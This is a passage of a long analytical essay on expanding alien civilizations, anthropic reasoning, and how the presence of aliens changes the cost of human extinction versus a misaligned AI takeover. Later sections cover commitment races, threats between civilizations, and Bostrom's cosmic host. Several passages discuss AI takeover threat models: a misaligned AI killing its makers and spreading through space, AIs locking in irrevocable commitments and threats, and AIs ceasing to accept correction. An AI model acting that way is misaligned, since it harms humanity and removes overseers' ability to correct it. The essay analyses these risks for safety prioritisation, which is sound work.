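The apparent numerical agreement between the two models doesn't confirm either one. In Hanson and colleagues' model, each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Kipping's threshold of one launch per million galaxies is equivalent to one per 7 million of Hanson and colleagues' galaxies, because they also count much smaller ones. But his threshold assumes a tenth of light speed, which they reject. At close to light speed, the threshold would be one per 7 billion of their galaxies.

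To estimate the occupied fraction *F*, Kipping has to add a rule about what our existence is evidence for. SIA is a rule that favors hypotheses that imply more observers like us. If civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate λ, a higher rate means more of them but also leaves less empty space for them to arise in. The number of observers like us is then proportional to λ(1 − *F*), which is largest when about 63% of the universe is full. A universe that is 99.9% full gets only about 2% as much weight as one that is 63% full.

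Kipping and Lewis argued that a half-full universe would require an unlikely balance between the rates at which civilizations arise and die out. Kipping points out that this argument doesn't carry over directly to his model, because they imagined a full universe as crowded with observers, whereas a full universe in his model has none like us. SSA, which treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, gives little reason to favor any particular fraction of the universe being full. In an infinite universe some empty regions always remain, and finding ourselves in one is no surprise.

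SIA also affects estimates of how likely humanity is to expand. Olson and Ord, in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), split the rate at which expanding civilizations appear into how often civilizations reach a human stage and the share of these that go on to expand. Suppose this share initially seems equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10,000, and the number of expanding civilizations is the same in both cases. The second case has a thousand times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA makes it a thousand times as probable as the first. This lowers humanity's average chance of expanding from about 5% to 0.02%.

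Expansion through space by an AI that killed its makers would also count as expansion from Earth. This reasoning therefore lowers the probability of expansion by a misaligned AI, as well as by humans or an aligned AI, and raises the probability of extinction or some permanent limit on what humanity can do. SSA can lead to a similar conclusion through the Doomsday argument if the reference class includes the members of expanding civilizations.

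Hanson and colleagues reach a related conclusion without choosing between these rules. With *n* at 6, we should expect another civilization to have existed at some time in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 civilizations stay quiet for each one that expands. We should expect one to be active now only if that ratio is more than 10 million, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years. Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading through space should therefore expect to find no other civilizations in the galaxy.

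### Why a half-full universe can look empty

A sky without visible aliens seems like strong evidence against a universe half full of expanding civilizations, but how strong depends on how fast they expand. If a civilization expands at a fraction *u* of the speed of light, its light has traveled 1/*u* times as far as its ships. For a civilization that started at a given time, the volume from which we could see it is therefore 1/*u*³ times the volume from which it would already have reached us. If half the universe is full, the chance that someone in the empty half sees no civilizations is ½ raised to the power (1/*u*³ − 1).

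| Expansion speed | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | Practically zero |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 39% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 98% |

This calculation assumes that a civilization visibly changes each galaxy as soon as it arrives, and that astronomers would notice the change at any distance. Under these assumptions, Kipping's example of a universe half full of civilizations spreading at a tenth of light speed can't be right, but it could be if their expansion were hard to see, which his model allows. The table also shows why Hanson and colleagues infer high speeds. In their model, a visible civilization would usually cover an area of sky much larger than the full Moon, so they think we could hardly have missed it.

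Fast expansion also gives little warning. Ord shows that a civilization spreading at half the speed of light is already halfway to Earth by the time anyone here can see that it has started. If one started a billion light years away and spread at 90% of light speed, its ships would arrive about 110 million years after its first light, ignoring cosmic expansion. A civilization could even hide completely by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer get ahead of its ships. Ord thinks a patient civilization might lose little by waiting, because the starlight wasted in the meantime may be only a small part of the energy it could eventually use.

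The empty sky fits equally well with there being no expanding civilizations, a possibility that Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* allows. Civilizations might also change their galaxies only subtly, in which case Hanson and colleagues could not infer from the empty sky that expansion is fast. Astronomers may be able to test this alternative, because the Hanson model predicts that if expansion is slower, the borders of alien regions would form many long circular arcs across the sky.

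## Whether others would use the resources we leave

Models of expanding civilizations estimate how many there are. To compare extinction with an AI takeover, we also need to know how much of humanity's share of space other civilizations would take if humanity never expanded, and what they would do with it. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) proposes a hypothesis about each. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis holds that we should make decisions assuming that expanding civilizations will claim most of the resources humanity would have used, whether or not humanity expands. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis holds that other expanding civilizations create about as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth would. If both are true, whether humanity expands matters much less than what it does if it expands.

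### Averaging over crowded and empty worlds

The first hypothesis concerns the recovered share. If humanity never expanded, other civilizations might use some of the resources humanity would have used, and the recovered share is the fraction they would use. Nobody knows how crowded the universe is, so any estimate has to average over possible worlds, and it depends heavily on how we weight them.

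Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, humanity has no rivals within reach and would settle 100 units of space that would otherwise go unused. In the other, humanity would settle only 5 units before rivals arrived, and the rivals would use all 5 if humanity didn't. Humanity's expected total is then 50 + 2.5 = 52.5 units, of which others would use 2.5, or about 5%, if humanity didn't.

A follower of EDT has to count her copies as well. If both worlds are equally vast, the crowded one probably contains more civilizations exactly like ours, so it counts for more:

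| Copies of us in the crowded world for each one in the empty world | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 83% |

This needs much less correlation than ECL does. Exact copies of us share our values, so our choices don't need to be evidence about what agents with different values would do.

Riché attributes a high recovered share to evidential reasoning and finds the first hypothesis mostly incorrect under pure CDT. But someone who follows CDT and accepts SIA gets the same shares as in the table, because SIA makes the crowded world 20 or 100 times as probable. Only people who reject both SIA and evidential reasoning get the low figure, and even they may have to act on the higher one if they give EDT some credence and accept the evidentialist's wager.

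Riché's lower estimate, 64%, comes from Finnveden's 2019 work on how often planets produce civilizations that travel between galaxies. Finnveden started with a very wide range of possible rates, then gave less weight to high ones because, at those rates, another civilization would probably have reached the Milky Way by now. Finnveden also gave less weight to low rates because they imply fewer copies of us.

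In a simplified version, let *x* be the number of civilizations we would expect to have reached us. The chance that none has is e^−*x*, and the number of copies is proportional to *x*. Multiplying these gives a combined weight of *x*e^−*x*, which is 0.09 when *x* is 0.1, 0.37 when *x* is 1, and 0.0005 when *x* is 10. The most heavily weighted rates are therefore about as high as they can be without making it surprising that none has reached us.

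Finnveden then simulated civilizations spreading at 80% of the speed of light through about 400 billion galaxies, with each civilization keeping whatever it reached first. On average, the region that humanity reached first made up 5% of the reachable universe. Without humanity, others would eventually have taken 64% of that region, and the rest would have stayed empty. When he changed his assumptions about when planets formed and how long intelligence takes to evolve, this share ranged from 49% to 81%.

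The higher estimate, 84%, relies on Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), where "grabby" civilizations are those that expand. Cook's model has eight uncertain parameters, including the number of hard steps in evolution, how long planets stay habitable and how fast civilizations spread. For someone who cares about total welfare and counts her copies, Cook weights each possible world by how many civilizations are in our situation, what share of them expand, and how much space each one ends up with. Riché measured the areas on one of Cook's graphs and found that, with these weights, 16% of humanity's resources would go unused if humanity never expanded.

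Neither figure tells us what astronomers should expect to find. With Cook's middle set of starting assumptions, the weight on humanity being alone in the observable universe depends almost entirely on how one reasons:

| Way of reasoning | Weight on humanity being alone |
|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% |
| Counting copies, total welfare | 0.2% |
| Counting copies, average welfare | 89% |
| SSA, with civilizations at our stage as the reference class | 85% |

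Someone who cares about average welfare has more influence in a world with few other inhabitants, so she should bet on that world. The SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who in Cook's view use the same rule without saying so. It also depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, SSA makes rivals likely after all, because otherwise humanity would have appeared strangely early. Even for someone who cares about total welfare, a high enough chance of war over resources would make it better to bet on an empty universe.

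### What extinction and misaligned AI would each cost

Let the value of humanity's future, if it expands with aligned AI, be 1. Suppose others would recover a share *s* of the resources humanity would have used, and would create *r* times as much value per unit as humanity would. If humanity goes extinct, the remaining value is *sr*, so the loss is 1 − *sr*. The factor *r* measures value by our own standards and excludes any extra weight that ECL might give to the others' standards.

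A misaligned AI that expands from Earth takes the same resources and keeps the others out. If it creates value *m* with them, the loss is 1 − *m*. Once such an AI has taken over, stopping it from expanding gains *sr* − *m*. If *m* is zero, the results are:

| Relative value *r* | Loss from extinction, *s* = 0.64 | Loss from extinction, *s* = 0.84 | Gain from keeping the AI out of space, *s* = 0.84 |
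|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 58% | 42% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 132% | 142% | −42% |

In the last row, the others do harm with the resources. Extinction is then worse than it would be if nobody else existed, and it would be better for a worthless AI to take the space than for the others to have it. With *s* at 0.84, even someone who expects humanity's expansion to do more harm than good should want humanity to expand if the others would do more than about 1.2 times as much harm per unit of resources as humanity would.

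The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* contrasts extinction with AI takeover in the same way, without the formula. One commenter calculated from Finnveden's rounded figure of 70% that preventing an AI takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction, if aliens are as good as humans and a future controlled by the AI is no better than empty space. At 84%, it would be about six times as good.

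Another commenter doubted that every AI catastrophe would look like this. A single superintelligence might kill everyone and then spread. But humanity might instead lose control gradually to many systems, and it is hard to tell whether those would keep aliens out. If an AI destroyed humanity and never left Earth, the loss would be the same as for any other extinction.

For the foundation choosing between pandemic prevention and AI safety, this argument changes the size of AI safety's 5,000 to 1 advantage but does not reverse it. If *s* is 0.84, *r* is 1 and every AI catastrophe leads to a worthless expansion, pandemic prevention keeps 16% of its value and AI safety keeps all of it, so the advantage rises to about 31,000 to 1. If *r* is −0.5 instead, the advantage falls to about 3,500 to 1. If the AI does not expand, the advantage remains 5,000 to 1. The argument could favor pandemic prevention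 only if a misaligned AI's future were almost exactly as good as humanity's.

The top row of the table is more optimistic about aliens than the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, because the hypothesis compares averages and other civilizations may also lose control of their AI. In a simplified version of Riché's model, suppose that half of all expanding civilizations, including any from Earth, end up under misaligned AI that creates nothing of value. If humanity survives and expands, its future is worth 0.5 on average. If it doesn't, other civilizations create 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 with humanity's share of resources. Preventing extinction then gains 0.08, stopping a misaligned AI from expanding gains 0.42, and replacing a misaligned AI with an aligned one gains 1.

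If only 1% of civilizations succeed at alignment, the first two gains shrink to 0.0016 and 0.0084, but the third is still 1. The reason to favor keeping AI at home over alignment work therefore has to be that humanity is worse at alignment than other civilizations, not that alignment is unlikely to succeed in general.

### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

Riché concludes that, if both hypotheses hold, longtermists should try to raise the chance that AI is aligned *given* that a civilization expands from Earth. At present they try to raise the chance that humanity expands *and* its AI is aligned.

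Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 30 end in an aligned expansion, 30 in a misaligned one and 40 in extinction. Averting 10 of the extinctions, with the same odds of alignment afterwards, gives 35 aligned expansions and 35 misaligned ones. This makes progress towards the old target but not the new one, because half of all expansions are still aligned. Stopping 10 of the misaligned AIs from expanding instead makes no progress towards the old target, but it raises the aligned share of expansions to 60%.

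Work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics would therefore lose much of its longtermist value, though the ordinary reasons for it would remain. Some neglected AI work would become more valuable. Riché gives the example of making early AI systems actively want not to colonize space. Their makers could remove this desire later if the systems proved willing to accept correction.

This plan has to work when alignment has failed. If an AI takes over despite being trained not to, its training didn't fully control what it wants, so a trained dislike of space might not last either. Riché thinks it shouldn't be extremely hard to influence what a misaligned AI wants, as long as people have some power to shape AI. That is possible, since training can fail in one respect and succeed in another. But even an AI that cared nothing for other galaxies might take them to keep possible enemies away.

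Riché also raises the possibility, which he considers pretty unlikely, that an AI could become able to destroy humanity before it can survive on its own and spread. Measures that stop weak AIs from taking over, but do nothing to improve alignment, might then only delay the takeover until an AI can reach the stars. By the new target, such measures could do harm. Acting on this argument would risk 8 billion lives on a guess about how well aliens use galaxies. The argument also leaves out what people could do with the extra time, such as working on alignment.

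### Whether others would create similar value

Riché starts from a principle of mediocrity: if we know nothing about how human ancestry affects the value of a civilization, we should expect ours to be about average. He gives two more reasons to expect other civilizations to have similar value. Predictions about the far future are so uncertain that we should shrink any differences we think we see towards zero. Also, few kinds of species may be able to start an expanding civilization, so those that do may resemble one another. The post on alien colonization adds that humans value things like fun and learning because they helped our ancestors survive, and the same could be true of aliens.

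His best guess is that other civilizations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity would, but he uses a more cautious 90% in his calculations. Multiplying this by 84% implies that others would recover about three quarters of the value of humanity's future, so preventing extinction would be worth about a quarter of what it would be if humanity were alone.

Those percentages look more precise than he claims they are. His 80% interval for *r* runs from 0.25 to 2. If *r* is 0.25, extinction would lose 79% of our future's value, but if *r* is 2, extinction would add 68% of that value, because the others would use the same resources so much better.

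Riché also collects earlier opinions on how humans compare:

- Tomasik thinks it plausible that humans are more compassionate than a random alien civilization. Our place might have gone to a species like bonobos, but it might also have gone to one like chimpanzees. On the other hand, he thinks that minds modeled on ours might experience more of what we recognize as suffering.
- Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that what we would want on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. We should therefore prefer humans to settle space.
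- DiGiovanni finds evidence on both sides. Humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and, in part, to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Beings whose values had nothing to do with ours might create less that we consider good, and also less that we consider bad.

These opinions all draw on a single example of a technological species. The argument for preferring humans is strongest for someone who thinks morality depends on what particular beings value, because other humans are more likely to share her values. The argument is weaker if there are moral truths that any intelligent species could discover. In either case, the people making the comparison may be biased in favor of their own species.

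In March 2025, participants in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* debated whether, on the margin, reducing the chance of extinction is better than improving the futures in which humanity survives. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis supports improving those futures.

One critic told Riché that the similarity hypothesis seems implausible because people can influence humanity's future but not the futures of aliens. He answered that the hypothesis is about how much value a civilization can be expected to create, not how much any of us can add to it. His answer is correct but incomplete. Aliens can influence their own futures too, so this ability favors humanity only if people would aim for something better, by our standards, than aliens would.

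That could make a great difference if nearly all value lies in a few rare kinds of future. Suppose that only such futures have value, that humanity has a 10% chance of reaching one because some people are trying to, and that an alien civilization has a 1% chance because it would reach one only by accident. Then *r* is 0.1, and extinction loses 92% of our future's value even if others recover 84% of the resources. So this view can restore most of the case for preventing extinction. But it also strengthens the case for improving the future. Raising humanity's chance from 10% to 20% would double the value of its survival and be worth slightly more than preventing a certain extinction.

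### Delay, and a second chance on Earth

Other civilizations would usually reach our share of space later than we would, and stars burn out in the meantime. Using Cook's results, Riché guesses that the delay could be from zero to 40 billion years or more. Over the longest of these delays, stars like the Sun would burn out, though small red ones would last. He thinks there is an even chance that advanced civilizations would get most of their energy from something that hardly decays, such as dark matter or loose hydrogen. Overall, he estimates a loss of about 6%, which lowers the recovered share from 84% to 79%. Each step is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact loss, since losing a quarter of the resources would still leave a share of 63%.

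Another civilization might also evolve on Earth. This could raise the recovered share even for someone who follows CDT and doesn't count copies, because it requires no aliens. The new civilization would start late, but by Ord's figures it would lose only a fifth of the reachable galaxies even after a billion years' delay.

Whether another technological species would evolve in time depends on which steps evolution would have to repeat. If only humans died out, complex cells and large animals would already exist. The step from such animals to a technological species might take 100 million years on average, and it would then almost certainly happen again in the billion years or so that the Earth is likely to remain habitable. But if that step is one of Carter's hard steps and takes 55 billion years on average, the chance is about 2%. A disaster that also killed most other animals would make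 the wait longer, and an AI that stayed on Earth might prevent any successor from evolving.

Riché quotes a 2023 exchange in which informed people disagree widely. MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably give a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after us, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the places we would have settled. If these chances are independent, and the newcomers would use those places as fully and as well as we would, extinction would lose only 1% of our future's expected value. Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If we are alone and no successor evolves on Earth, extinction would lose all of our future's value.

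## Conflict when expanding civilizations meet

If humanity or an AI from Earth expands, it may eventually meet the civilizations that would otherwise have used the same space. The two sides could agree on a border, merge or fight. Because of the distances between them, they would have to decide how to behave long before they knew anything about each other.

### What each side knows at contact

Suppose two civilizations start expanding at the same time from home worlds a distance *D* apart, both at speed *v*. Each frontier covers half the distance, so the frontiers meet after *D*/(2*v*). Light from each launch, travelling at speed *c*, reaches the other side's advancing frontier after *D*/(*v* + *c*). These formulas ignore cosmic expansion, which would delay both events.

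If *D* is 1 billion light years and *v* is 80% of light speed, the frontiers meet after 625 million years. Each frontier first sees the other side's launch after 556 million years, which leaves it 69 million years to prepare. The home worlds can't see the other side's launch until 1 billion years have passed, 375 million years after the frontiers meet. A report from the frontier arrives no sooner, because it can't travel faster than the light from the launch. Even if the home worlds reply at once, their instructions reach the border 875 million years after contact.

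| Expansion speed | Frontiers meet after | Frontier's notice | Home learns of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 333 million years | At the moment of contact |
| 80% | 625 million years | 69 million years | 375 million years after contact |
| 90% | 556 million years | 29 million years | 444 million years after contact |
| 99% | 505 million years | 2.5 million years | 495 million years after contact |

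Hanson and colleagues infer from the lack of visible alien civilizations that such civilizations expand faster than half the speed of light. At those speeds, people at home would learn of an encounter too late to direct the response, so an AI at the frontier would need to carry a policy for contact. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that one side of an intergalactic civilization could make a deal with aliens that the other side hears about only a billion years later, and that the civilization's deals might contradict each other. He thinks the civilization should agree on standards before it spreads out.

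The home civilization could still revise the policy for a while after launch. If the ships travel at 80% of light speed, a light-speed message sent within 125 million years of launch would reach the frontier before contact. At 99% of light speed, the message would have to be sent within 5 million years. The ships would also have to accept such updates and be able to tell them from forgeries.

### Why rational civilizations might fight

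Suppose the two sides dispute 100 galaxies. Side A would win a war with 60% probability, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 galaxies by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 galaxies from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any border that gives A between 50 and 70 galaxies is better for both sides than war.

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that settlements like this exist under very broad conditions, which makes it puzzling that rational states ever fight. He found two main explanations. His account is about human states, so applying it to civilizations run by AI is an informal extrapolation.

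One explanation is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. If A thinks it would win with 80% probability while B puts A's chance at 40%, A won't accept fewer than 70 galaxies and B won't accept fewer than 50, so no border satisfies both. Distance makes such disagreements more likely. In the example above, when the civilizations meet, observers at each frontier see the other side's home world as it was 500 million years earlier.

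AI might make it easier to share this information safely. A civilization that revealed its weaknesses unconditionally could invite an attack. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes devices that reveal a party's information, or commit the party to an agreement, only if the other party's device meets certain conditions. It shows that these devices can produce efficient agreements in some cases where unconditional disclosure can't, and explains how to build them as computer programs.

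The other explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a settlement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's rising power was a major cause of the First World War. Similarly, A might have only a few ships at the border at first, with reinforcements due to arrive over millions of years. B might prefer a fair border to a war but attack anyway, because it doesn't trust A to respect the border once the reinforcements arrive.

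An AI-led civilization might be better than a human one at making promises that bind all its ships. If every ship ran the same program and couldn't change it, a promise made by the first ship would also bind the ones behind it. But the other side would have to verify that ships millions of light years away were running the program it had inspected. The home civilization would also be unable to correct a mistake in the program.

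Fearon considered a third explanation for war, that some prizes can't be divided. For instance, two civilizations might both want the black hole at the center of a galaxy. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, he found this less convincing because the parties could trade other things or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem. If one side had a 60% chance of winning a war, drawing lots with the same odds would avoid the destruction, but only if the loser accepted the result.

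### Racing to commit

An AI that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. With the original numbers, suppose A commits itself to fight unless it gets 65 of the 100 galaxies. B would get 35 by giving in and 30 by fighting, so it gives in. But B could equally commit itself to fight unless it gets 45, and A would then get 55 by giving in and 50 by fighting. If both commit, their demands add up to 110 and they go to war, although each would have got more by giving in.

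*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the term "commitment race", from a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, for the danger that parties will rush to make incompatible commitments. The report is about AI systems on Earth. It points out that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI.

On Earth, a party can check whether its rival has already committed to a policy. Two expanding civilizations might each commit hundreds of millions of years before either could see the other, so neither could take the other's commitment into account by observing it first. An AI might still commit to being stubborn because it expects others to predict this and give in, and if both sides reason this way, they fight.

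The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, A and B could agree that whenever their commitments would lead to war, they will instead draw lots, with each side keeping the chance of winning it would have had in the war. This saves the 10 galaxies that would be lost in the fighting. They don't have to agree on what would be fair, but they do have to keep bargaining as if failure still meant war. Otherwise, the milder consequences of failure would tempt them to demand more.

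The center warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out such arrangements. Its research plan therefore includes tests and datasets for AI models.

### Attack and defense over long distances

A border is more likely to last if defending it is easier than attacking it. Arguments about whether defense would be easier for civilizations that control whole galaxies are informal and assume that nobody discovers new physics.

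Planets are easy targets. According to Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013), a one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light has about half the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. He roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble would give 12 to 24 hours' warning of a probe approaching Earth at 12% of light speed. An attack with a powerful enough laser would give no warning. Because planets and stars move predictably, an attacker could aim at them even from another galaxy.

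Moving targets are much harder to hit. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would see a target here as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a free-flying habitat changed its speed by one meter per second at the start of those 5 million years, it would end up about 160 billion kilometers from where the attacker expected it, which is about a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

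A missile can adjust its course, but it gives more warning. At 90% of light speed, a missile from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Defenders would only need to deflect it. Changing its sideways speed by one meter per second a thousand years before impact would make it miss by more than 30 million kilometers, unless it could correct its course. An invasion fleet would have to carry fuel to slow down, and the braking would be easy to see.

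These arguments suggest that defenders have the advantage in a conflict between two galaxies whose inhabitants have prepared by spreading out and moving unpredictably. They don't apply to a young civilization that lives on one planet. At the shortest distances, attackers may have the advantage. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space*, which is about US Space Force operations, argues that better weapons, mobility and tracking favor attackers in space.

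War may therefore be most likely in galaxies that both civilizations reach at about the same time. Their forces would be light years apart instead of millions of light years, and neither would have had long to prepare. How much this matters overall depends on how far behind the border an attack can reach. If a civilization has a radius of 500 million light years and rivals on all sides, attacks that reach 2.5 million light years inwards threaten 1.5% of its volume, and attacks that reach 50 million light years threaten 27%.

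### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest* popularized the idea that civilizations should stay hidden and destroy any others they find, because none can be sure what another intends, and one that is harmless now may become dangerous by the time anyone learns more about it. Such behavior could also explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

Some formal work supports part of this view. Game theorists call it a Hobbesian trap when two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) finds that, in a model of civilizations, reasoning about what the other side thinks, and what it thinks you think, makes the trap worse.

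High speeds could also make hiding more attractive. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers hypothetical vessels travelling so close to light speed that signals sent during the last year of their approach arrive only 0.15 seconds before they do. It argues that such sudden threats give civilizations a strong motive to hide or strike first.

In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024), AI language models played civilizations. Without communication delays, the militaristic ones declared war as soon as they met another civilization. Delays postponed the fighting and gave the target time to arm or find allies, but a target that kept its peaceful policies fell further behind. The models learned from human writing, so the results may be better evidence of how people write about war than of what a superintelligence would do.

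Critics object to both the advice to attack other civilizations and the advice to hide from them. The economist Noah Smith argues in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* that the game theory doesn't work. He distinguishes the claim that we should fear a murderous civilization from the much stronger claim that it is rational to become one. A commenter on *Dark Forest Theories* points out that humanity has never tried to hide, and that large projects such as a Dyson swarm would be visible anyway.

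Korhonen uses the Cold War to argue against a first strike on another civilization. In 1954, an American military study group proposed deliberately provoking a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. He argues that no country has ever launched a preventive nuclear attack partly because of fear of retaliation. An alien attacker would also risk retaliation, since survivors or witnesses might strike back. A civilization too powerful to fear retaliation would gain little security from destroying a weak one. If the powerful civilization were also very old and hostile, it would have had time to put weapons near most stars, and waiting for its victims to develop technology would be a poor strategy.

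His argument doesn't cover attacks motivated by ideology, and it assumes that advanced civilizations have plenty of room. He doubts that any civilization strips every star system it reaches, since we see no sign of one in our galaxy. However, in the models of expanding civilizations, each side wants galaxies that the other could take. His argument is therefore a better reason to think that a distant civilization wouldn't bother to destroy the Earth than to think that two expanding civilizations would stay at peace.

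*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) centers on the possibility of witnesses. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined assume that everyone who could act is already known, but a civilization that has found one neighbor can't be certain that it has found them all.

In one of Dam's examples, a civilization knows that its neighbor will attack. It has a 90% chance of surviving each period without an attack, and the neighbor's attack would have a 99% chance of destroying it. A first strike would have a 90% chance of destroying the neighbor. Over three periods, the civilization can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking gains it 0.72 periods if the two civilizations are alone.

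But an unseen third party might destroy the neighbor anyway, attack the civilization if it has struck first, and help it if it hasn't. In the worst case for striking, doing nothing is better by almost 0.9 periods. If the chance that an unseen party acts is *w*, striking is certain to remain the better choice only if

0.72 × (1 − *w*) ≥ 0.9*w*,

which means that *w* can be at most about 44.5%. The limit falls to 39.8% with seven periods and 3.9% with 201. Dam proves that it is always below 50%, whatever the civilization knows about its neighbor, unless it knows that every alternative would destroy it.

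When *w* is higher, this shows only that striking is wrong under some beliefs about what the unseen party would do. Someone who was sure that no unseen party would ever help, or reply to a strike, could still favor striking. The same limit applies to arguments for peace that consider only the known neighbor. Dam describes a case where attacking helps by attracting attention. A weak enemy notices the striker and attacks it first, so a stronger enemy decides that the striker may no longer be there and goes elsewhere.

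### Threats, waste and peaceful borders

War destroys things that both sides could have used, but a threat can be worse because it may involve creating something terrible that would otherwise never have existed. Suppose a ruthless civilization demands ten galaxies from a compassionate one, and threatens to fill one of its own galaxies with minds in torment if it doesn't get them. If the compassionate civilization would rather lose fifty galaxies than let this happen, giving up ten looks like the better choice. The threat wouldn't work on an AI that cared only about making paperclips, because the torment wouldn't matter to it.

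Such possibilities help explain why the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works mainly on preventing future suffering, studies how AI systems bargain. Soares expects a rational AI to refuse to give in when simulators threaten it, but refusing deters threats only if the other side can predict the refusal before committing to the threat. If, before they meet, one civilization has committed to punishing every refusal and the other to always refusing, the first will create the tormented minds and nobody will gain anything.

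One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal. The compassionate civilization would build its AI to care as much about preventing a harmless event, such as the destruction of some useless kind of object, as about preventing suffering. Anyone who wanted to threaten it could then target those objects instead, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. For this to work, the other side would have to believe that the AI had this goal and find it at least as easy to exploit as the AI's concern about suffering. Nobody knows how likely such threats between civilizations are.

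If defense has the advantage, each civilization may keep the galaxies it reached first. They would still waste some energy if both stayed ready for war, because spreading out and moving around uses energy less efficiently than building next to stars.

Two civilizations that trusted each other could build a joint AI to pursue a weighted sum of their goals, the kind of compromise that Treutlein's model of ECL requires. They would gain most from merging if their goals were compatible. If one side valued living planets and the other valued computation, the first could keep the planets while the second used the starlight that missed them. Two sides that wanted to turn the same matter into different things could only divide it. In either case, each side would have to trust the joint AI to keep to the agreed weights, so the commitment problem would come up again.

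### What could be decided now

People don't need to write a treaty with aliens this century, because the home civilization would have millions of years after launching its spacecraft to improve its policy. Avoiding an AI that commits itself too early or stops accepting corrections is more urgent. AI developers could train systems not to make irrevocable demands or use threats, and to look for less destructive alternatives to conflict. This would also help if powerful AI systems on Earth came into conflict with one another. Such work falls within AI safety, so it affects how the foundation should spend its AI safety money more than whether it should favor pandemic prevention over AI safety.

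Humanity would lose little territory by limiting early expansion. Ord's small estimate of the loss from delay left out rivals who might take the same galaxies, but the geometry above can include them. If humanity launches a thousand years after a rival a billion light years away, and both spread at 80% of light speed, the border ends up 400 light years closer to Earth than it would have been. With such rivals on every side, humanity would lose about one part in 400,000 of its territory. Even a tiny improvement in the chance of aligned AI would justify that loss.

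Signaling policy matters mainly for any quiet civilizations nearby. Korhonen considers it fairly safe to send messages, because a paranoid civilization would have to worry that a message was bait to expose attackers. He is more cautious about interstellar probes, since any fast spacecraft is also a weapon and others might feel threatened by the ability to build one. Messages could do little to prepare for a meeting between expanding civilizations. If humanity and a civilization a billion light years away both started expanding today at 80% of light speed, a greeting sent now would reach the other home world 375 million years after the frontiers had met.

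## Bostrom's argument from a cosmic host

A civilization that may share the universe with simulators, distant aliens or more powerful AI has to decide how far to defer to them. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, looks for one policy that covers them all. His "cosmic host" consists of whatever entities have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. The draft manuscript, mostly a list of nested bullet points, argues in four steps:

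1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. Its members may share norms.
3. We have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
4. We should therefore build superintelligence that becomes a good cosmic citizen, which means that it respects the norms and contributes to the wider community.

On this view, building an AI to serve only humanity, or to impose human norms at all costs, might be like raising a child to be selfish or arrogant.

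### Who might belong to the host

The first step is the easiest to accept because many things could make it true. We may live in a simulation, the universe may be big enough to contain advanced civilizations, or there may be a god. Even superintelligences that humanity builds later would count.

Bostrom adds that the probability that we are simulated can depend on whether many-worlds is right. Suppose that a fair quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator ever arises, and that any simulator would run a billion copies of our period. If there is only one world, a follower of SSA gives about a 50% chance to being simulated. If many-worlds is right, both outcomes happen, each with a weight of ½. The simulated copies then have a total weight of 500 million and the unsimulated originals a total weight of 1, so she should be almost sure that she is simulated. But the expected number of simulated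 copies is 500 million either way, so someone who cares impartially about all of them may have no new reason to act differently.

Lincoln Cannon's *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) interprets the host religiously. Cannon thinks it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This argument needs an extra premise, such as the simulation argument or a large world, because some civilization has to be the first to reach superhuman intelligence, and it could be ours.

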